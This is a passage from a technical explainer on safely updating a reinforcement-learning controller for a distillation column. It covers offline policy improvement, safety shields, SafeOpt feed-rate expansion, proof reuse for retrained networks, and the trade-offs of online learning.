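The 2015 method does this without a simulator, using *importance sampling* on the old policy's logs. It weights each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to make the same moves. Each weight is the product of one ratio per step, so it soon becomes extreme. If the new policy is 10% more likely to make the recorded move at each of 100 steps, the run's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, and a few such runs dominate the estimate. The method also needs an old policy that varied its moves at random. If the column's agent always responds to a given state in the same way, the log has no information about any other response.

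*Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies this idea to flexible bus routes, where a controller makes decisions in real time. The method calculates high-confidence lower bounds from logged trips, using part of the data to make the bounds as tight as possible, and trains a network on them to guide further improvement of the policy.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the learner decline to choose when the evidence is weak, leaving those cases to the baseline. A test on a second part of the data must then confirm that the combined policy is an improvement. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method kept its rate of false approvals at or below 5%. However, it chooses between two options in each case, whereas the column's agent makes a long series of moves, each affecting the next.

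A single value can also hide a trade-off, such as less steam but an unsteady draw-off. *SNPL* (2025) addresses this with several guardrail measures. It narrows down the candidate policies, corrects the lower bounds because the same data helped to select the candidates, and accepts only policies whose bounds are all above zero. Of these, it returns the one with the best estimated result on the main goal, or the baseline if none qualifies. For the column, the guardrails could be the level margin and the steadiness of the draw-off, with steam as the main goal. This seems the most useful of the newer rules for a plant, though it doesn't replace the separate test of the 5-point limit.

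### Keeping the old action where data are scarce

Another rule works on individual actions. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published it in 2019 as *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, or SPIBB. The program counts how often each action $a$ appears in the data for each state $s$. If the count $N(s,a)$ is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy has to choose that action exactly as often as the baseline did:

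$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{baseline}}(a\mid s)\quad\text{if}\quad N(s,a)<N_\wedge .$$

The program can improve the rest. On the column, it could change the agent's moves at a feed of 90 tonnes, where there are thousands of examples, but would leave them unchanged at 118 tonnes.

The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than any plant has. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives a formula for a threshold that is sure to be high enough. For a toy problem with 50 states and 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, 90% confidence and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the highest possible value, the threshold is millions of recordings per state-action pair. In practice, researchers usually pick a threshold themselves and calculate what loss is then possible.

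Engelen and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by pooling it. If engineers know that the same unknown probability, such as the chance that a certain component fails, applies in several situations, they can combine recordings from all of them to estimate it. They also remove actions that could not be part of the best policy whatever the unknown probabilities are. In the benchmarks, these techniques reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude. On the column, engineers could pool records of how the draw-off valve responds at feeds of 85 and 95 tonnes, but this would be wrong if the valve sticks at only one of those feeds.

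A more basic problem is that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the method guarantees an approximate improvement on the baseline but not safety. In the recalibrated simulator of the column, the baseline version let the level stray 5.8 points at a feed of 118 tonnes with a fouled reboiler. Because data from that region are scarce, SPIBB would keep the moves that engineers wanted to replace.

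Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which removes dangerous actions before the program starts to improve the policy. It works in three steps:

1. The program estimates from the data how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and puts an interval around each estimate. Together, the intervals contain the true values with a chosen probability, 90% in the experiments.
2. For each action, it calculates the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state that is consistent with the intervals, assuming the best available moves afterwards.
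3. It bars every action for which this probability is above a limit. The baseline has to obey the same bars.

Scarce data make the intervals wide. For a single transition at 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of ±78 percentage points after 3 recordings and about ±10 after 200. Rarely tried actions therefore look dangerous, which is appropriately cautious for a plant.

The team repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four small benchmarks, the largest of which was a maze with about 118,000 states and two moving ghosts. In the maze, the average of the worst 1% of runs with the shield was better than the average of all runs without it, whatever the amount of data. The shield made the most difference when data were scarce. But the method requires a list of which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible at all, and an engineer might leave out the transitions caused by a stuck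 valve. If every action in some state exceeds the limit, the program picks from those closest to it, and the guarantee no longer holds there. The column's levels and feeds vary continuously, so they would also have to be divided into a finite number of states.

### From 120 to 130 tonnes an hour

All these rules favour conditions under which the plant has already run. An operator who wants to run the column at 130 tonnes has to go beyond those conditions, because there are no data from above 120. The simulator can show whether the plan is plausible, but someone eventually has to raise the feed to the real column.

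SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015, is a rule for deciding how far to go at each step. It uses a lower confidence bound $l(x)$ on a safety measure at a tested setting $x$, and a limit $L$ on how fast that measure can change. A new setting $x'$ is permitted if

$$l(x)-L\,|x'-x|\ \ge\ h,$$

where $h$ is the required value. In words, even if things get worse as fast as they possibly can, the new setting still has enough margin.

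For the column, let the measure be the level margin, the number of points left before the 5-point limit at the worst moment of a standard test with a small change in feed. The required margin is 1.0, which corresponds to the warning value of 4 points. At 120 tonnes the lower bound on the margin is 3.0 points, and engineers believe that the margin falls by at most 0.4 points per tonne. The first step may therefore add

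$$\frac{3.0-1.0}{0.4}=5\text{ tonnes},$$

which takes the column to 125. Tests there give a new lower bound of 2.5 points. The next step may add $(2.5-1.0)/0.4=3.75$ tonnes, up to 128.75. To cover the remaining 1.25 tonnes, the tests at 128.75 have to give a bound of at least $1.0+0.4\times1.25=1.5$ points. If the bound there is only 1.2, the next step ends at 129.25, and if it is 1.0 or less, the widening stops.

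Everything depends on the 0.4. If the margin really falls by 0.6 points per tonne, it could be zero at 125, and with 0.8 the level could exceed its limit by 1 point on the first step. The error may also be invisible at lower feeds. Suppose the reboiler has fouled and the steam valve is 81% open at 100 tonnes. If the opening rises in proportion to the feed, the valve is fully open at about 123 tonnes. Up to that point the margin might fall by 0.4 points per tonne, just as engineers expected, and beyond it by 1.5. At 125 tonnes the margin would then be

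$$3.0-3\times0.4-2\times1.5=-1.2\text{ points}.$$

The first results do not justify replacing 0.4 with 0.1 and going straight to 130, even though the bound fell only from 3.0 to 2.5 between 120 and 125, or 0.1 points per tonne. Both figures are lower bounds, and the second may be high simply because engineers collected more data at 125, so the actual decline may be steeper. Neither figure accounts for a valve that reaches its limit at 127.

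Later versions of SafeOpt, such as the one Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used to tune a drone's controller in 2016, drop the separate $L$ and rely on a statistical model of the measure. The assumption about how smoothly the plant behaves is then part of the model, where it is harder to check. For the column, it seems better to keep an explicit $L$ and derive it from physics by calculating when each valve and pump reaches its limit. Engineers can also take steps of 1 or 2 tonnes, even when the rule permits 5, and stop if the margin falls faster than expected.

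The steam valve calculation also gives a condition for the new approval. With a clean reboiler, the valve is 62% open at 100 tonnes, so it would be about 81% open at 130. To stay at or below 90% at 130 tonnes, the valve must be no more than 69% open at 100. The operator could therefore approve 130 tonnes only while the valve meets that condition, and return to a limit of 120 or less as the reboiler fouls.

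Running above 120 tonnes an hour requires evidence for other parts of the plant as well as the agent. At 130 tonnes an hour, 8% more liquid enters the column while the high-level trip is closing the feed valve than at 120, so engineers have to check the trip point and the relief devices for the higher flow. The fallback controller has to cope with that flow too. The trials need a temporary authorisation, and the final limit needs a new approval with enough scenarios drawn from the wider range. The council advises developers to consider limiting the output of systems that optimise operation, since pushing conditions to the limit can make the plant unstable.

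### Reusing a formal proof

Engineers can prove some properties of a policy instead of testing them. For example, a verification program could prove that the column's agent commands a draw-off opening of at least 40% whenever the level is 3 points high, for every feed from 80 to 120 tonnes. Retraining changes the network and a wider envelope adds inputs, so either seems to make the proof useless.

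*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) shows when parts of a safety proof remain usable. A neural network calculates its output in layers, and many proofs also proceed layer by layer. For each layer $i$, the verification program stores a set $S_i$ that contains every value the layer can produce for the permitted inputs. If the last set contains only acceptable commands, the safety property holds.

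After fine-tuning, which means retraining that adjusts an existing network slightly, the program can check each changed layer $f'_i$ by itself:

$$f'_i(S_{i-1})\subseteq S_i .$$

The original conclusion holds for the new network if every layer still maps all values in the stored set before it into the stored set after it. Each check is small, and the checks can run in parallel. For a wider range of inputs, the program only has to follow the new inputs until their values fall inside a stored set, after which the old proof covers them. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails a check may still be safe, but engineers have to verify more of it again, or all of it.

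Another of their methods uses a bound on how fast the output can change, much like SafeOpt's $L$. Suppose the old proof showed that the draw-off command is at least 46%, when the property requires only 40%, and that the command changes by at most 0.5 percentage points per tonne of feed. Raising the feed limit by 10 tonnes can then lower the command by at most 5 points, to 41%, so the property still holds. A program can calculate this bound from the network's weights, whereas the 0.4 in the feed trial had to be guessed. Retraining can change the bound, so the program has to recalculate it afterwards.

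Cheng and Yan tried the approach on a one-tenth-scale model car whose network used a camera image to pick the next point to steer towards. Verifiers can now handle much larger networks than they used to. Around 2017, a common test case was a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The developers of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, report that it can handle some image networks with millions of weights, though typically for very small changes to a given image. Process control policies are often much smaller. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* used networks with two layers of 50 neurons or three layers of 50, 25 and 10. The number of neurons is probably not the main difficulty for a policy of that size. A proof for the column is harder because it has to cover the whole operating envelope rather than a small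 region around one input.

Like Gordon's proofs about sequences of actions, a proof about the network covers only the agent's commands and not the column's response.

### Learning while the plant runs

Online learning leaves little time for these checks, but the Liaison Council does not forbid it. Its guideline has separate requirements for offline updates and online learning at each of its three levels of internal quality:

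| Internal quality level | Offline update | Online learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply the same quality management as in the original development | Examine in advance what unexpected deterioration could do, and limit the range of operation if necessary |
| 2 | Before the update, run regression tests with the test data from development | Check the results of learning regularly, and act immediately if performance misses its requirements |
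| 3 | Test with data from operation, the original test data and regularly updated test data | Check quality before the learning takes effect, suspend updates if deterioration is too great, and keep a way to update offline |

The column's agent needs level 2. At that level, after a harmful online change, the agent can keep controlling the valves until the problem is found at the next regular check. Only level 3 requires a check before the change. Since the agent moves valves directly, an operator who allows online learning would be wise to adopt the level 3 requirement anyway.

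The results of learning are hard to check because the agent may still be learning. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) proposes three monitors for the learning process. The first estimates how well the agent knows its environment by calculating how much error scarce data could cause in the estimated value of each state. It reports success when this error is below a few per cent for every state. The second compares the current policy with an estimate of the best possible one. In the paper's example, the policy passes if it is certain to achieve at least half of the best value and could be achieving 70% or more. The third predicts how many steps the agent will need to evaluate a new policy. In the example, it predicted 62 steps and the agent needed about 30.

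The example is a made-up police patrol schedule with 18 states and 3 actions, and the method works only for finite problems. The first monitor also needs every action to have occurred at least once in every state. If engineers divided a column's level into 20 bands, its feed into 10 and the position of each of its two valves into 20, there would be 80,000 states. With 9 possible moves in each state, the agent would have to try 720,000 combinations, which would take at least 500 days at one a minute. Many of these are combinations nobody should try, such as closing the draw-off when the level is already high.

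Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho note that the third monitor must relearn the plant's behaviour before it can make a proper prediction for a changed environment, so it would be least informative just after the reboiler or a valve has changed. None of the three monitors checks whether the policy is safe, since an agent can have high confidence in a policy that runs the level close to its limit.

For the column, simpler monitors are more practical. After every update, a program could run the new policy on a fixed list of a thousand stored states and measure how far its commands differ from the baseline version's. The council also asks developers to watch for abnormal changes in the training error. A sudden jump in this error or in the difference from the baseline would be a good reason to stop learning and keep the last approved weights.

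The best argument for online learning is that frozen releases always lag behind changes in the plant. If a catalyst loses activity within days, a policy that took a month to train and approve is out of date when it starts. During that month the plant runs on a policy known to be poor, which carries its own risks. An online learner can also make many small corrections, each easier for the plant to absorb than one large change every quarter.

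However, the agent learns from faults as readily as from real changes. If the level gauge reads wrongly for eight hours before anyone notices, an agent that updates itself every five minutes will have made 96 updates from false readings. During a quiet month, the agent can also forget how to handle high feeds, with no regression test to reveal the loss. After an incident, investigators may be unable to tell which weights were in control. Each version also runs too briefly to build up a useful record. Sen and colleagues, who favour continual learning, still advise caution where a failure could seriously harm people or the environment, and suggest that experts supervise the learning.

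Whether the policy should learn online depends mainly on how fast the plant changes compared with how fast the operator can approve a release. The column's reboiler fouls over months, so retraining a frozen version about once a quarter is enough, and online learning would add risk for little benefit. A process that changes within days is a better candidate for online learning, provided that independent trips cover the serious harms. Even there, the operator can keep the learning in a separate system, as the IET suggests, and have a program test the result every night before a person decides whether to release it.

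### Tuning a fixed recipe

Operators can also limit what the agent can learn. Many batch processes follow a recipe, a fixed sequence of steps such as "raise the feed at this rate until the reactor holds this much". Experts usually choose the numbers by hand. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, a reinforcement learning agent chooses them, but it can't change the steps.

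The test case was a simulated industrial reactor that makes a polymer. Its recipe has three phases and 14 parameters, including how fast the feed increases, the target temperatures, and the settings of the temperature controller. The agent chooses each parameter's value based on the reactor's state, and ordinary PI controllers (PID controllers without the derivative part) handle the rest of the control.

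Across 50 batches with different starting conditions, the tuned recipes broke no limits and were on average more than an hour faster than the manual recipe. The researchers also trained 288 agents that controlled the reactor directly. Only 58 of them finished all 50 batches, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5% of the recorded states, the better one in 1.54%. The tuned recipes' result is strong, but it comes from one simulated reactor, and 50 batches without a violation are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 6% of batches breaking a limit.

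The method suits re-verification well because people can read what the agent has learned. Retuning a recipe might only raise a target temperature by two degrees, whereas retraining a network changes thousands of weights. Engineers can approve a range for each number in the recipe in advance and test the whole range.

On the column, the recipe could have four parameters: the level at which the draw-off starts to open further, how far it opens per point of level, how much steam the agent adds per tonne of feed, and how fast the valves may move. Five values of each give 625 combinations. Running each combination through 30 scenarios takes 18,750 simulated tests, or about six hours on fifty computers at a minute per test. The settings are tested together because two that are harmless separately can make the level swing when both are at the top of their range.

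After that, the agent could even tune the four numbers while the column runs, as long as a separate program keeps them within the ranges engineers have tested and limits how often they change. This would give the plant some of the benefit of online learning, but the agent couldn't discover a response that the recipe doesn't contain, such as lowering the feed before an expected cold night. If one of the numbers keeps returning to the edge of its range, the column has probably changed, and engineers should find out how before they widen the range.
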